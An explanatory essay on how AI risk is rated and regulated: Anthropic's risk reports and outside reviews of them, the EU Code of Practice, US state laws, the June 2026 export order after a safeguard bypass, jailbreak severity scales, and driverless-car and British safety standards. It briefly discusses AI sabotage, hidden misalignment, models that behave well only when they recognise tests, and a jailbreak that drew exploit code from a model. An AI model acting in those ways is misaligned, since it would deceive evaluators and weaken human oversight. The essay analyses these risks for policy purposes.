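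In Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for February, the company rated four kinds of catastrophic risk from its models:

- Sabotage by an AI model: "Very low but not negligible".
- Automated research that speeds up technology dangerously: "Very low".
- Help with known chemical or biological weapons: "Very low but not negligible".
- Help with new chemical or biological weapons: "Low risk, but with substantial uncertainty".

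These ratings cover only the most severe harms, such as threats to human existence or the destabilisation of global systems, so they don't help a customer worried about bad medical advice. The report concluded that Anthropic's work so far passed a cost-benefit test for society, so "low" also meant low enough given the benefits the company expected.

The ratings don't come with probabilities, and explanations in words don't help much. In 2025 Anthropic explained "very low but not negligible" by writing that two earlier models did not pose "a significant risk" of actions that "contribute significantly to later catastrophic outcomes". METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, quotes this definition in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). A reader who didn't know what "very low" meant would still have to work out how large a risk, and how large a contribution,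 counts as significant.

Where the February report does give a number, it is relative. Anthropic prioritizes kinds of sabotage that could raise the likelihood of a global catastrophe by, for example, 50% or more. A 50% increase adds 0.05 percentage points if that likelihood is 0.1%, but 5 points if it is 10%.

The report separates two versions of each risk. "Marginal" risk is what Anthropic's systems add to the risk from other developers' systems. "Absolute" risk is what the whole industry would pose if every developer had models and practices like Anthropic's. This sense of "absolute" differs from a fixed limit, but it is valuable because it prevents a company from using its rivals' risks to make its own look small. In the earlier example of three reckless developers, each could report a marginal risk of 2.88 percentage points, but on Anthropic's definition each would have to report an absolute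 risk of about 89%.

In April, Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) rated the risk from a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, as "very low, but higher than for previous models". The first half is an absolute claim and the second is a relative one. A rise from one in a million to two in a million would fit both claims, and a rise to one in 10,000 might too.

#### Why "very low" became "low"

In its August report, Anthropic raised its risk rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". This category covers harm from a model's own unacceptable reasoning or aims. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic cited recent incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. The company thought its arguments probably still supported "very low", but raised the rating because it was less certain.

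Letting uncertainty raise a rating is sensible, and US nuclear regulators do something similar when they compare the mean of the possible risks with a limit. But a reader can't tell from the label alone whether the models had become more dangerous or Anthropic had become less sure about them.

The two ratings also cover slightly different risks, because the sabotage category changed between February and August. In February, it included innocent mistakes by a model in high-stakes situations. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, points out in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the August category left out honest mistakes and sloppy code.

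Mowshowitz also notices that one of the report's supporting claims rates the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment as "low". The overall risk can't be smaller than the risk from one source, so the overall rating could not have been "very low" unless the rating for engineered misalignment was too.

#### Adding up words

Verbal ratings are hard to combine. Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* rates it "very unlikely" that the company's models have severe, pervasive misalignment that it doesn't know about. Four claims support this rating, based on Anthropic's experience with earlier models, its experiments with adversarial training, how it trained the current models, and its tests of them. Two of the claims are that such misalignment is "unlikely", and the other two are that it is "somewhat unlikely".

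Whether these add up to "very unlikely" depends on how far the four lines of evidence overlap. Suppose "unlikely" means 20% and "somewhat unlikely" means 35%, and that each figure is what somebody would conclude from that evidence alone after starting at even odds. A probability of 20% is odds of 0.25 to 1, and 35% is about 0.54 to 1. If the four lines of evidence are independent, the odds multiply:

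0.25 × 0.54 × 0.54 × 0.25 ≈ 0.018

This is a probability of about 1.8%. If all four depend on the same doubtful assumption, they count as little more than one line of evidence, and the probability could stay near 20%. A model that recognises tests and behaves well during them could undermine several of these lines of evidence at once. Mowshowitz thinks this problem weakens Anthropic's tests more than the company acknowledges.

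The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change gives its probability words numerical ranges. "Unlikely" means at most 33%, "very unlikely" at most 10% and "exceptionally unlikely" at most 1%. On that scale, 1.8% would be "very unlikely" and 20% "unlikely", so a reader could see that the two conclusions differ. But the scale describes only probability, and risk also depends on how bad the outcome would be. A one-in-eleven chance of human extinction would be "very unlikely", though hardly anybody would call it low risk.

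### When nobody has found any harm

Anthropic's August report also corrected one of its February ratings. From May 2025 to April 2026, the filters meant to stop its models from helping with biological weapons did not run on the platforms where contractors rate and test the models. About 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges. The Next Web reports that the fault also switched off logging, so Anthropic had to go back to the raw transcripts.

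Anthropic searched the transcripts with one of its models, which flagged 1,197 as high risk. Of these, 757 came from the company's own teams, and most of the rest came from exercises in which people deliberately tried to get harmful answers. Staff read the remaining 62, along with 30 randomly chosen transcripts from the exercises. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a few conversations could have had both harmless and harmful uses.

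This is much better evidence than silence would have been, but the search can't count what the model failed to flag. Also, if Anthropic drew the 30 transcripts from the 378 flagged exercises, then by the rule of three, up to about 10% of those exercises could have contained misuse that the sample missed.

Anthropic concluded that the fault was very unlikely to have raised real-world risk. It still changed its rating for February from "very low" to "low", because the first report had not considered these platforms. It also wrote that the discovery made other unknown problems of the same kind more likely. Evaluators who have found no harm should be less confident in that result when they discover that they missed a whole area, even if they then find no harm there either.

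### Low risk, but perhaps over the threshold

A model can pose a low risk and still cross a capability threshold. Anthropic's policy includes an early-warning threshold for AI that greatly speeds up AI research. Anthropic's August report said that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

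These two findings are compatible, because an early warning should come before the danger. The first supports continuing to use the July models, while the second suggests that Anthropic should already have been preparing stronger safeguards for their successors.

In May, METR (2026) also judged that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its "very low" rating for automated research. The rating could still be correct, but an insurer or regulator who relies on it needs a good argument for it as well.

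The threshold was hard to apply. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR later estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI's contribution probably explained most of the increase. The uncertainty interval ran from about 1.3 to 3 times the earlier rate, which includes values well below and well above a doubling. Ajeya Cotra of METR concluded from the findings and Anthropic's policy that the company seemed to have already crossed its threshold.

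The public can check little of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the information could speed up other developers. Readers can learn METR's conclusion, but they have to trust its judgement of evidence they can't see.

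An outside review can also be much narrower than this one. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on Anthropic's internal version of the August report, and the reviewers describe it as relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto the review but removed nothing. "Independently reviewed" can therefore mean either that outsiders examined a company's internal data or that they read its report and checked the reasoning.

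Companies can also rewrite a threshold while their models are close to it. Anthropic's threshold for new biological and chemical weapons used to cover AI that could "significantly help" people trying to make them, but in August it covered AI that could "functionally substitute" for scarce human experts. The Next Web reports that, according to Anthropic, its models may give such people significant help but don't meet the new threshold. The models were therefore below the threshold in August, but might not have been under the old wording.

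### First place with a C+

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks, graded nine AI companies on their safety practices in its *AI Safety Index* (July 2026). Anthropic received the highest grade, a C+.

| Rank | Company | Overall grade | Score (maximum 4.3) | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | D+ |
| 2 | OpenAI | C | 2.28 | D+ |
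| 3 | Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | D |
| 4 | Meta | D+ | 1.32 | F |
| 5 | Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | F |
| 6 | Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | F |
| 7 | xAI | F | 0.65 | F |
| 8 | DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F |
| 9 | Mistral | F | 0.33 | F |

A panel of seven experts graded each company in six areas, using evidence on 37 indicators. They applied what the Institute calls absolute performance standards, so the best company did not automatically get an A. Without Anthropic in the index, OpenAI would have come first with a C. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth between the winter and summer editions, but its grade rose only from D to D+.

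Existential safety covers a company's plans for preventing AI from causing human extinction or a similar catastrophe. Anthropic and OpenAI share the top grade in this category, a D+. A customer who must choose one of the nine companies can use the ranking, but the D+ would be more useful to a government deciding whether any of them should build much more powerful systems.

The grades assess practices such as testing, governance and openness, not risk itself. A company with poor practices and a weak model could pose less danger than one with better practices and a very capable model. The standards are also less fixed than the word "absolute" suggests, because each expert chose how much weight to give the evidence. The Institute keeps the experts' individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't see how much they disagreed.

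### Low risk now and high risk within a decade

The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (September 2026) reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, judged current models to be low-risk but personally put the risk of human extinction above 10% within a decade. Both claims can be true because the first covers only models that exist today, while the second includes models from every developer over the next ten years, including those not yet built.

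Suppose AI has a 0.02% chance of causing extinction this year. If the annual risk stayed the same, the total over ten years would be about 0.2%. If it doubled every year as models became more capable, it would reach 10.24% in the tenth year, and the total would be:

1 − (0.9998 × 0.9996 × … × 0.8976) ≈ 19%

Almost half of that total comes from the final year. These figures are invented, but they show that a low risk this year is weak evidence about the risk over the whole decade if the systems are changing quickly.

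The claims also matter for different decisions. If Hubinger is right about both, the first supports keeping today's models in use, and the second is a reason to be very cautious about building their successors. The claims still overlap, because a current model could sabotage safety research or corrupt the training of a later one. Anthropic's August report counts such effects as part of the present risk. Mowshowitz would like the reports to estimate the risk from future models too.

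### What a usable statement names

A decision-maker can act on a claim of low risk if it names six things:

- The system, including the version and the safeguards around it.
- The harm, since a model may be unlikely to help with weapons but often give bad medical advice.
- The period, which should say when the assessment expires as well as when it began.
- The exposure, such as the number of users or risky requests.
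- The anchor, whether that is a rival, the world without the model or a fixed limit.
- The uncertainty, including what the assessors could not examine.

An invented statement for the chatbot that fails 1,000 times a day might read: "From January to June 2027, version 3 of this chatbot, with its current filters and up to 10 million risky medical requests a day, will cause about 18 deaths through bad advice. The plausible range is 6 to 54, and the limit is 60. We have tested it only in English." The estimate assumes that one failure in 10,000 leads to a death. A regulator could challenge that assumption or decide that 60 deaths is too many. If traffic doubled, the top of the range would rise to 108, and the developer could no longer claim to be within the limit.

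## Which kind of threshold do AI regulators use?

Regulators of the most capable AI models mostly leave the choice of threshold to developers. The European Union, California and New York tell companies to write their own, without saying how much risk is acceptable. The US government went further in June 2026, when its order led Anthropic to switch off Claude Fable 5, but it didn't publish the standard the model had failed. Britain's law on driverless cars is more definite, because it uses a careful and competent human driver as the benchmark.

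### The EU's self-written limits

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, which are risks of harm large enough to affect public health, security or society as a whole. The safety chapter of the EU's *Code of Practice* (2025) sets out one way to comply. Signing the Code is voluntary, and following it doesn't prove that a company has obeyed the Act.

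The Act defines systemic risks by comparison with the most advanced models. Such a risk must be specific to capabilities that match or exceed theirs, so a model can fall outside the definition when rivals overtake it. The Act also presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its developer used more than 10²⁵ computing operations to train it. This figure is fixed, so it covers more models as the industry grows. The experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter had about 5 to 15 companies in mind. They warned that hundreds of models could exceed the figure within a few years, and asked the European Commission to update it or find another test.

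Under Commitment 4 of the Code, a developer may release a model only if it finds each systemic risk, and the overall risk, acceptable. The developer also decides what "acceptable" means. For each risk, it must:

- define tiers based on what a model can do, to which it may add other measures, such as estimates of risk
- make the tiers measurable
- include at least one tier that the model has not reached
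- explain how it uses the tiers to judge whether the risk is acceptable, and why that method works
- leave a safety margin for later gains in capability, weak tests and safeguards that fail.

A developer can use other criteria if tiers don't suit a particular risk, except for the four risks the Code names: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and large-scale manipulation.

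These tiers are capability thresholds. The Code also requires an estimate of how probable and severe the harm would be, but a verbal score such as "moderate" is enough. Two companies could both sign the Code without writing down how much risk they accept, even if one privately accepts a one-in-1,000 chance of a major attack each year and the other a one-in-100,000 chance.

The consequences of exceeding the limit are much firmer than the limit itself. A developer that finds a risk unacceptable must withhold, restrict, withdraw or recall the model as necessary, and must add safeguards and reassess the risk before going ahead.

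The Code is also stricter about the quality of a developer's work than about the level of risk it accepts. It repeatedly calls for "state of the art" methods, which it defines as going beyond best practice, meaning the methods that developers of these models accept as the best. The Code therefore judges a developer's work against the rest of the industry. A company that only matches its typical rival falls short, which should push standards up. But the best available method may still be poor if nobody has a good way to estimate a risk such as a pandemic.

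### When a comparison earns lighter duties

The Code reduces a developer's duties if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than a "safe reference model". The developer makes the comparison separately for each systemic risk. A reference model has to meet three conditions:

- It was on the market before the safety chapter came out on 10 July 2025. Alternatively, it has been through the full risk assessment with an acceptable result, and the AI Office, the EU body that supervises these models, has received the report.
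- The developer making the comparison knows enough about the reference model's design, capabilities, tendencies and safeguards.
- There are no other reasonable grounds to believe that the reference model's risks are unacceptable.

The new model then has to meet three conditions of its own:

- The developer foresees no materially different way in which it could cause the harm.
- It scores no higher than the reference model on quick benchmarks of general ability and of abilities relevant to the risk. The developer may disregard negligible measurement error and minor gains that don't materially increase the risk.
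- No known difference in capabilities, tendencies or safeguards could foreseeably cause a material increase in risk, and there are no other reasonable grounds to suspect one.

A developer has to allow a wide margin if it is unsure about the reference model or its own measurements. A model that qualifies gets certain exemptions.

| Duty | Usual rule | Similarly safe or safer model |
|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluation of the model | Required, unless the developer searches and finds no qualified evaluator | Not required |
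| Free access for independent evaluators after release | Required | Not required |
| Updated report to the AI Office every six months | Required for a developer's most capable models, with some exceptions | Not required if the model qualifies on every systemic risk |
| Public summary of the model's risk report | Required where it helps to assess or reduce systemic risk | Not required |
| Public summary of the company's safety framework | Required where it helps to assess or reduce systemic risk | Not required if all the company's models qualify |

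The developer still has to decide whether the risk is acceptable, maintain safeguards and report serious incidents. It also has to justify to the AI Office its comparison with the reference model. If that model no longer qualifies as a reference, the developer has six months to find another or do the work it skipped.

Most of these exemptions reduce outside scrutiny, so a mistaken comparison is more likely to go unnoticed. The limit on capability reduces the danger, because a model that clearly outperforms every earlier one can't qualify. The exemptions therefore mainly suit smaller or cheaper models and modest updates.

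A model released before July 2025 can serve as a reference even if nobody has assessed it under the Code, much as US medical devices could claim equivalence to untested devices from before 1976. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), developers have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into line with the Act. A model could therefore serve as the reference for other models before its own developer has to show that it complies. The Code excludes a reference model if there are reasonable grounds to think it unsafe, but this protects the public only if somebody has looked for such grounds.

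It is also unclear whether the Code prevents risk creep. It doesn't expressly forbid developers from using each new model as the reference for the next, with a small gain in capability each time. But the AI Office could object that a model can't be a reference if its developer skipped parts of the assessment, because that assessment is incomplete.

### Competitors' models and open models

A developer could in principle use a competitor's model as its reference, but it would rarely know enough about it. The Code presumes sufficient knowledge only of the developer's own models and of models for which it has everything a full assessment needs, including the parameters. OpenAI, for example, doesn't have all of this for Claude. An open-weight model comes closer to qualifying because anyone can download its parameters, but they don't show everything about how it was trained.

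The Code also has no equivalent to the competitor clauses in companies' own frameworks. A reference model must pose an acceptable risk, so a company can't use a competitor's dangerous model as the standard.

A company might still use the competitor argument by writing acceptance criteria under which a risk is acceptable if its model adds little to what rivals' models already allow. It would then have to convince the AI Office that this rule keeps the overall risk acceptable, which would be hard if the rivals' models were dangerous. Comparisons can also count as evidence, since the Code lists market analyses of what other models can do among the ways to gather information about a risk.

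Open models have a more direct effect on security requirements. Commitment 6 requires developers to protect their models from theft and leaks, but exempts any model whose capabilities are "inferior" to those of at least one model that anyone can download. Google DeepMind's framework makes a similar allowance.

This reference point rises whenever somebody publishes a stronger open model, and it is hard to lower again because people keep their copies. A developer could have to guard a model one day but not the next. The Code also doesn't explain how to compare models with different strengths. A model that is worse than an open one at most tasks but better at designing toxins would still be worth stealing.

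### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission has had the power to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. Its powers include requesting information, getting access to models and recalling them, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu. The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...* (August 2026) reports that fines can reach 3% of a company's global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

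A risk limit that a company sets for itself restrains the company only if someone else can reject the limit, and the Commission now can. But the Commission has no fixed level of risk to compare it with, so officials would have to argue that the company's reasons for the limit were bad. That is slower and less predictable than showing that the company had exceeded a fixed limit.

The approaching European and American deadlines led companies to publish more. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published fuller frameworks, but that the frameworks sometimes lacked quantitative thresholds, truly independent audits or clear authority over decisions.

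A company could also follow the Code's structure closely without being safe. METR (2025) published a template for a safety framework, drawn mainly from the Code and partly from California's law. METR warned that the template might not fully comply with either and said it did not believe the document "reduces risks to acceptable levels".

### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies most of its duties to companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a framework explaining how they set and assess thresholds for catastrophic capabilities and how they apply safeguards. They must also summarise their risk assessments when they release a new model. They must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent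 danger. The state can fine a company up to $1 million per violation.

SB 53 doesn't set a level of acceptable risk, because its severity cut-off has no probability attached. The state can fine a company for breaking its own published framework, so a company that promises less is less exposed to fines.

The law limits which comparisons a company can make. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes information that people can already get in a substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model (the kind of general-purpose model behind chatbots). A developer can therefore defend its model by arguing that a textbook contains the same information, but not by arguing that a competitor's chatbot provides it. The law sets no date for this comparison, unlike OpenAI, which uses a baseline of 2021. If somebody posts instructions from a chatbot on a website, a developer could therefore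 argue that the website is now a source other than a foundation model.

New York came closer to setting a limit. The RAISE Act, as the state legislature passed it in June 2025, would have banned large developers from releasing a model that created an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". Courts would have had to decide what was unreasonable, as Learned Hand did with the tugs' radios. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after agreeing with the legislature on amendments that dropped the ban and brought the law close to California's. The law, which is due to take effect on 1 January 2027, will require developers to publish their safety frameworks and report safety incidents within 72 hours, but it won't set an acceptable level of risk either.

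### The order against Fable 5

When federal officials wanted to stop Fable 5 in June 2026, they had no AI safety law with a threshold to apply. They used export controls, which restrict who may receive sensitive American technology.

Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 share the same underlying model. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company released Fable to the public with strong safeguards, and gave Mythos, which has fewer safeguards, only to a few trusted partners for defensive work. Three days after the release, the government acted on a report from Amazon that somebody could bypass Fable's safeguards.

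Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that officials spent hours on the morning of 12 June trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at the company said the government called at 1 p.m. and gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take down both models because of a "national security threat", with no further details. A formal letter followed at about 5:30 p.m., and by about 10 p.m. users had lost access to Fable.

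The letter required Anthropic to get a licence before giving either model to any foreign person anywhere in the world, including its own foreign employees. In *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the law firm Mayer Brown called the use of export controls on AI models unprecedented. Americans could legally have kept using Fable, but Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it shut everyone out. The order restricted access by nationality instead of by how risky the models were or how likely a user was to misuse them.

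#### The government's reasons

Officials gave several reasons for the order, and each implies a different standard.

- **Foreign militaries.** Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) carries a Reuters account of the letter. In it, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited the risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could use the models. Semafor's *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* adds that China could also try to copy the model.
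- **Dangerous abilities.** Officials maintained that the bypass unlocked dangerous cyber capabilities, according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic told them that other available models could easily do the same, but this didn't change their minds.
- **Anthropic's response.** The White House adviser David Sacks wrote that the government had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that he refused. An earlier report from Fortune (2026) sets this beside Anthropic's statement that the authorities had not identified specific concerns. A senior official also blamed the company's "recklessness" in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, and another told Politico that the controls were "a last resort", as the privacy association IAPP reported.

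Only the second reason is about how dangerous the model was. If the concern was foreign militaries, the standard was about who had access to the models, and if it was Anthropic's response, the order punished the company's conduct regardless of risk.

The government had not published the order when Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) analysed it, so outsiders couldn't examine the reasoning in full. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a House committee in July that other agencies had not formally reviewed the decision and that the law didn't require them to.

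#### Was the comparison a good answer?

Anthropic says Amazon's researchers got Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic then tried the same tasks on other models. Less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. All eight models that Anthropic named, including its small, cheap Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration.

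If those results are right, the outputs in Amazon's report gave attackers almost nothing new. It is harder to know what else the bypass could have unlocked. Anthropic describes Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, as better at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. Even if the report had contained ten outputs drawn at random from everything the bypass could produce, and weaker models had matched all ten, up to about 26% of the bypass's possible outputs could still be beyond any other model, at 95% confidence.

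Anthropic deliberately blocks many requests that are probably harmless, as a safety margin, and it concluded that the bypass had got past only this margin. It also reported that nobody had found a universal jailbreak for Fable, which the think tank CNAS (2026) defines as added text that gets a model to answer many different kinds of forbidden request. But Anthropic had a strong interest in finding the bypass minor, and officials had to decide within days.

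The order is hard to explain with either kind of threshold. Fable would have passed a relative threshold, and GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 would also have failed an absolute one, but the order named only Anthropic's models. It makes more sense if officials were judging how powerful the model was without its safeguards, or Anthropic's willingness to cooperate.

#### What the outcome leaves open

Over the next two weeks, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, to block the behaviour in Amazon's report. It blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, but it also stops more harmless coding requests. Anthropic made four commitments to the government as well:

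- early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to their safeguards
- prompt warnings about significant jailbreaks and misuse
- staff and computing power for joint research
- work on a shared, voluntary safety standard for the industry.

Lutnick then told the company in a letter of 30 June that it no longer needed a licence (Cyber Security News, *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, 2026).

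The outcome doesn't show which of these changes mattered. Anthropic's account doesn't mention any blocking rate that the government required, so a developer can't tell whether 95% would have been enough. The figure also covers only one technique, and somebody may find another.

Anthropic reports that researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If so, the department had halted a model whose safeguards its own specialists rated highly, and the commitments may have mattered more than the classifier.

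The government's handling of Mythos 5 adds to the doubt. It restored some US organisations' access to the model on 26 June, four days before it lifted the controls on Fable, even though Mythos has fewer safeguards. That order is more consistent with a concern about who uses a model than with a concern about how well its developer safeguards it.

The government also did not say whether it would treat another company's model the same way. Anthropic has since called for rules that apply equally to all leading developers and for a lasting, transparent process for government involvement in releases.

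### Scoring a jailbreak by what it adds

Part of the dispute was about whether the bypass was serious, and the industry had no agreed way to measure that. In early July, Anthropic published a draft scale that it had worked on with partners. It runs from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Four scores determine the level:

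- **Capability gain:** how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools.
- **Breadth:** how many different targets or kinds of attack it works on.
- **Ease of weaponisation:** how little effort it takes to turn the jailbreak into a working attack.
- **Discoverability:** how easily an attacker could get hold of the technique.

The total sets a minimum level, which assessors may raise but not lower. But if the capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak gets a 0. If Anthropic's account is correct, the bypass that led to the June order would probably get a 0, because every model the company tested could produce the same demonstration. The draft scale therefore incorporates the argument that officials had rejected.

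This anchor moves over time. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find the flaw that month, when no other tool could, would have been serious. The same jailbreak would score 0 today because every scanner detects the flaw. Anthropic points out that the model's behaviour is the same in both cases and that the level changes "because the baseline moved".

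That is reasonable for Log4Shell, because defenders have had years to fix it. It is less reasonable when the baseline moves because other AI models have become more dangerous, which can happen with any post-AI baseline. If five companies' models can all be jailbroken into writing the same new attack code, the fifth company can score its jailbreak at 0, even though attackers now have five ways to get the code.

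Fable's safeguards depend partly on the same kind of comparison. Anthropic tries to stop Fable from finding vulnerabilities that other widely available models can't easily find. Once those models can easily find them, requests to do so move into a lower-risk category, which Anthropic expects to allow more often. But Anthropic aims to block help with ransomware or with sabotaging power and water systems regardless of what help other models provide.

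In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum proposed an industry-wide system for grading jailbreaks on capability gain, scope and ease of deployment (Ferreira, 2026, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*). These closely resemble criteria in the draft by Anthropic, which is a member of the Forum. Scoring capability gain requires a baseline, and in 2025 the Forum had described the choice of baseline for AI risk as an open question.

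Ferreira compares the system to CVSS, the standard scale for software vulnerabilities. CVSS separates a flaw's basic severity, which is meant to stay constant, from circumstances that change over time. Log4Shell's basic score is still 10 out of 10, although scanners now find it easily. A jailbreak scale could likewise have separate scores for how much harm the unlocked help could do and how much of that help is available elsewhere. Officials and Anthropic could then have agreed on both scores in June and argued only about which one to base the decision on.

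### Driverless cars and the careful driver

Relative thresholds are easier to apply to driverless cars because people already do the same job, and governments have counted human drivers' crashes for decades. Regulators still have to decide which drivers to compare the cars with.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to write safety principles with two aims. Driverless cars should be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", and their use should make the roads safer than they would otherwise be. The first aim is much stricter than matching the average driver, since the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones.

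Suppose all drivers together cause four injury crashes per million miles, and careful drivers cause one. A driverless car with 60% fewer crashes than average would cause 1.6, so it would still fail the British standard, which compares it with careful drivers. That comparison is also harder to measure than one with the average driver, because nobody records how many miles careful people drive.

The second aim covers the total number of crashes, which a crash rate leaves out. If driverless cars cut crashes per mile by 30% but cheap rides increased traffic by 50%, total crashes would rise by 5% (0.7 × 1.5 = 1.05), even though each car would be safer than the ones it replaced.

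California's treatment of Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, shows that a good average safety record may not be enough to satisfy a regulator. Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (November 2026) reports that the company analysed more than 270 million driverless miles and found 82% fewer injury crashes than among comparable human drivers. California still barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways on 11 November, after several had entered a construction closure and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said there were no injuries or collisions. The company then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide but continued to operate on city streets.

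The two positions don't contradict each other. Waymo's figure is an average over all its driving, so it could be accurate even if the cars handled freeway closures badly, because closures make up a tiny share of the miles. The British standard of a "careful and competent" driver fits the incident better than a crash rate does, because such a driver doesn't try to get around a police roadblock, even if nobody gets hurt.

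Even 270 million miles is too few to establish much about deaths. US roads have roughly 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, so average traffic would produce about three over that distance. If Waymo's cars had been involved in none, the rule of three would put the upper bound on their death rate at 1.1 per 100 million miles, barely below the human rate.

A software flaw can also affect every driverless car that runs the same version, whereas a driver who misreads a closure affects one car. By the end of November, Waymo had issued two safety recalls, one of which had no fix yet, according to Carscoops' *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (November 2026). An average crash rate from past driving does little to predict how much harm such a flaw could do across a fleet in one day.

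## Can relative and absolute thresholds be combined?

A regulator can require an AI system to meet both a relative threshold and an absolute one. This prevents a dangerous model from passing just because competing models are dangerous too. AILuminate has both kinds of threshold but doesn't combine them this way, because a model has to satisfy only the rule for the grade it receives.

The three invented chatbots illustrate the effect. Their violation rates are still 0.4% (A), 2% (B) and 7% (C), and a fourth chatbot, D, has a rate of 0.9%. The reference model's rate is 2% in the first period, 6% in the second and 0.5% in the third. A relative limit of 1.5 times that rate is therefore 3%, then 9%, then 0.75%, while the fixed limit stays at 1%.

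| Period | Relative only | Fixed only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| First (reference 2%) | A, B and D pass; C fails | A and D pass; B and C fail | A and D pass; B and C fail |
| Second (reference 6%) | All four pass | A and D pass; B and C fail | A and D pass; B and C fail |
| Third (reference 0.5%) | A passes; B, C and D fail | A and D pass; B and C fail | A passes; B, C and D fail |

The four chatbots don't change, so every reversal comes from changes in the reference model. Under the relative rule, C fails in the first period, passes in the second because its 7% is only about 1.2 times the reference rate, and fails again in the third. B and D pass in the first two periods and fail in the third. The fixed limit produces no reversals. When both rules apply, only D's result changes, because the relative limit drops below D's 0.9% in the third period.

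For A, B and C alone, the combined rule gives the same results as the fixed limit. The relative rule makes a difference only when the reference rate falls below about 0.67%, since 1.5 times that is 1%. In the third period, D fails the relative rule, although it is as safe as it was when it passed. Its developer may need a long time or a lot of money to improve it.

### Britain's upper limit and the zone below it

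British safety law has a way to decide how much more to demand of a company that is already within the limit. *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), published by the workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), divides risks into three zones. British nuclear regulators also use these zones.

| Zone | One person's risk of death per year | What the company must do |
|---|---|---|
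| Unacceptable | Above 1 in 1,000 for workers, or 1 in 10,000 for the public | Reduce the risk or stop, unless there are exceptional reasons to continue |
| Tolerable | Between the two limits | Make the risk as low as reasonably practicable |
| Broadly acceptable | Below 1 in a million | Usually nothing more, unless a reasonably practicable measure is available |

"As low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP, gets its meaning from a 1949 Court of Appeal judgment, *Edwards v. National Coal Board*. A company must weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it, and may refuse a safety measure only if it can prove that these would be grossly disproportionate to the risk. HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* gives two easy cases. Spending £1 million to save five workers from bruised knees is grossly disproportionate, but spending it to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people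 is not.

HSE has no formula for the cases in between. Its nuclear inspectors start from rules of thumb, under which costs may be up to three times the benefits for risks to workers, twice for low risks to the public and ten times for high ones. In 2001 HSE valued preventing one death at about £1 million.

Suppose an AI system causes 16 deaths a year, and each halving of that number costs its developer £5 million a year.

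| Halving | Deaths prevented a year | Cost per death prevented | Required at a factor of 2? | Required at a factor of 10? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 8 | £0.6m | Yes | Yes |
| Second | 4 | £1.25m | Yes | Yes |
| Third | 2 | £2.5m | No | Yes |
| Fourth | 1 | £5m | No | Yes |
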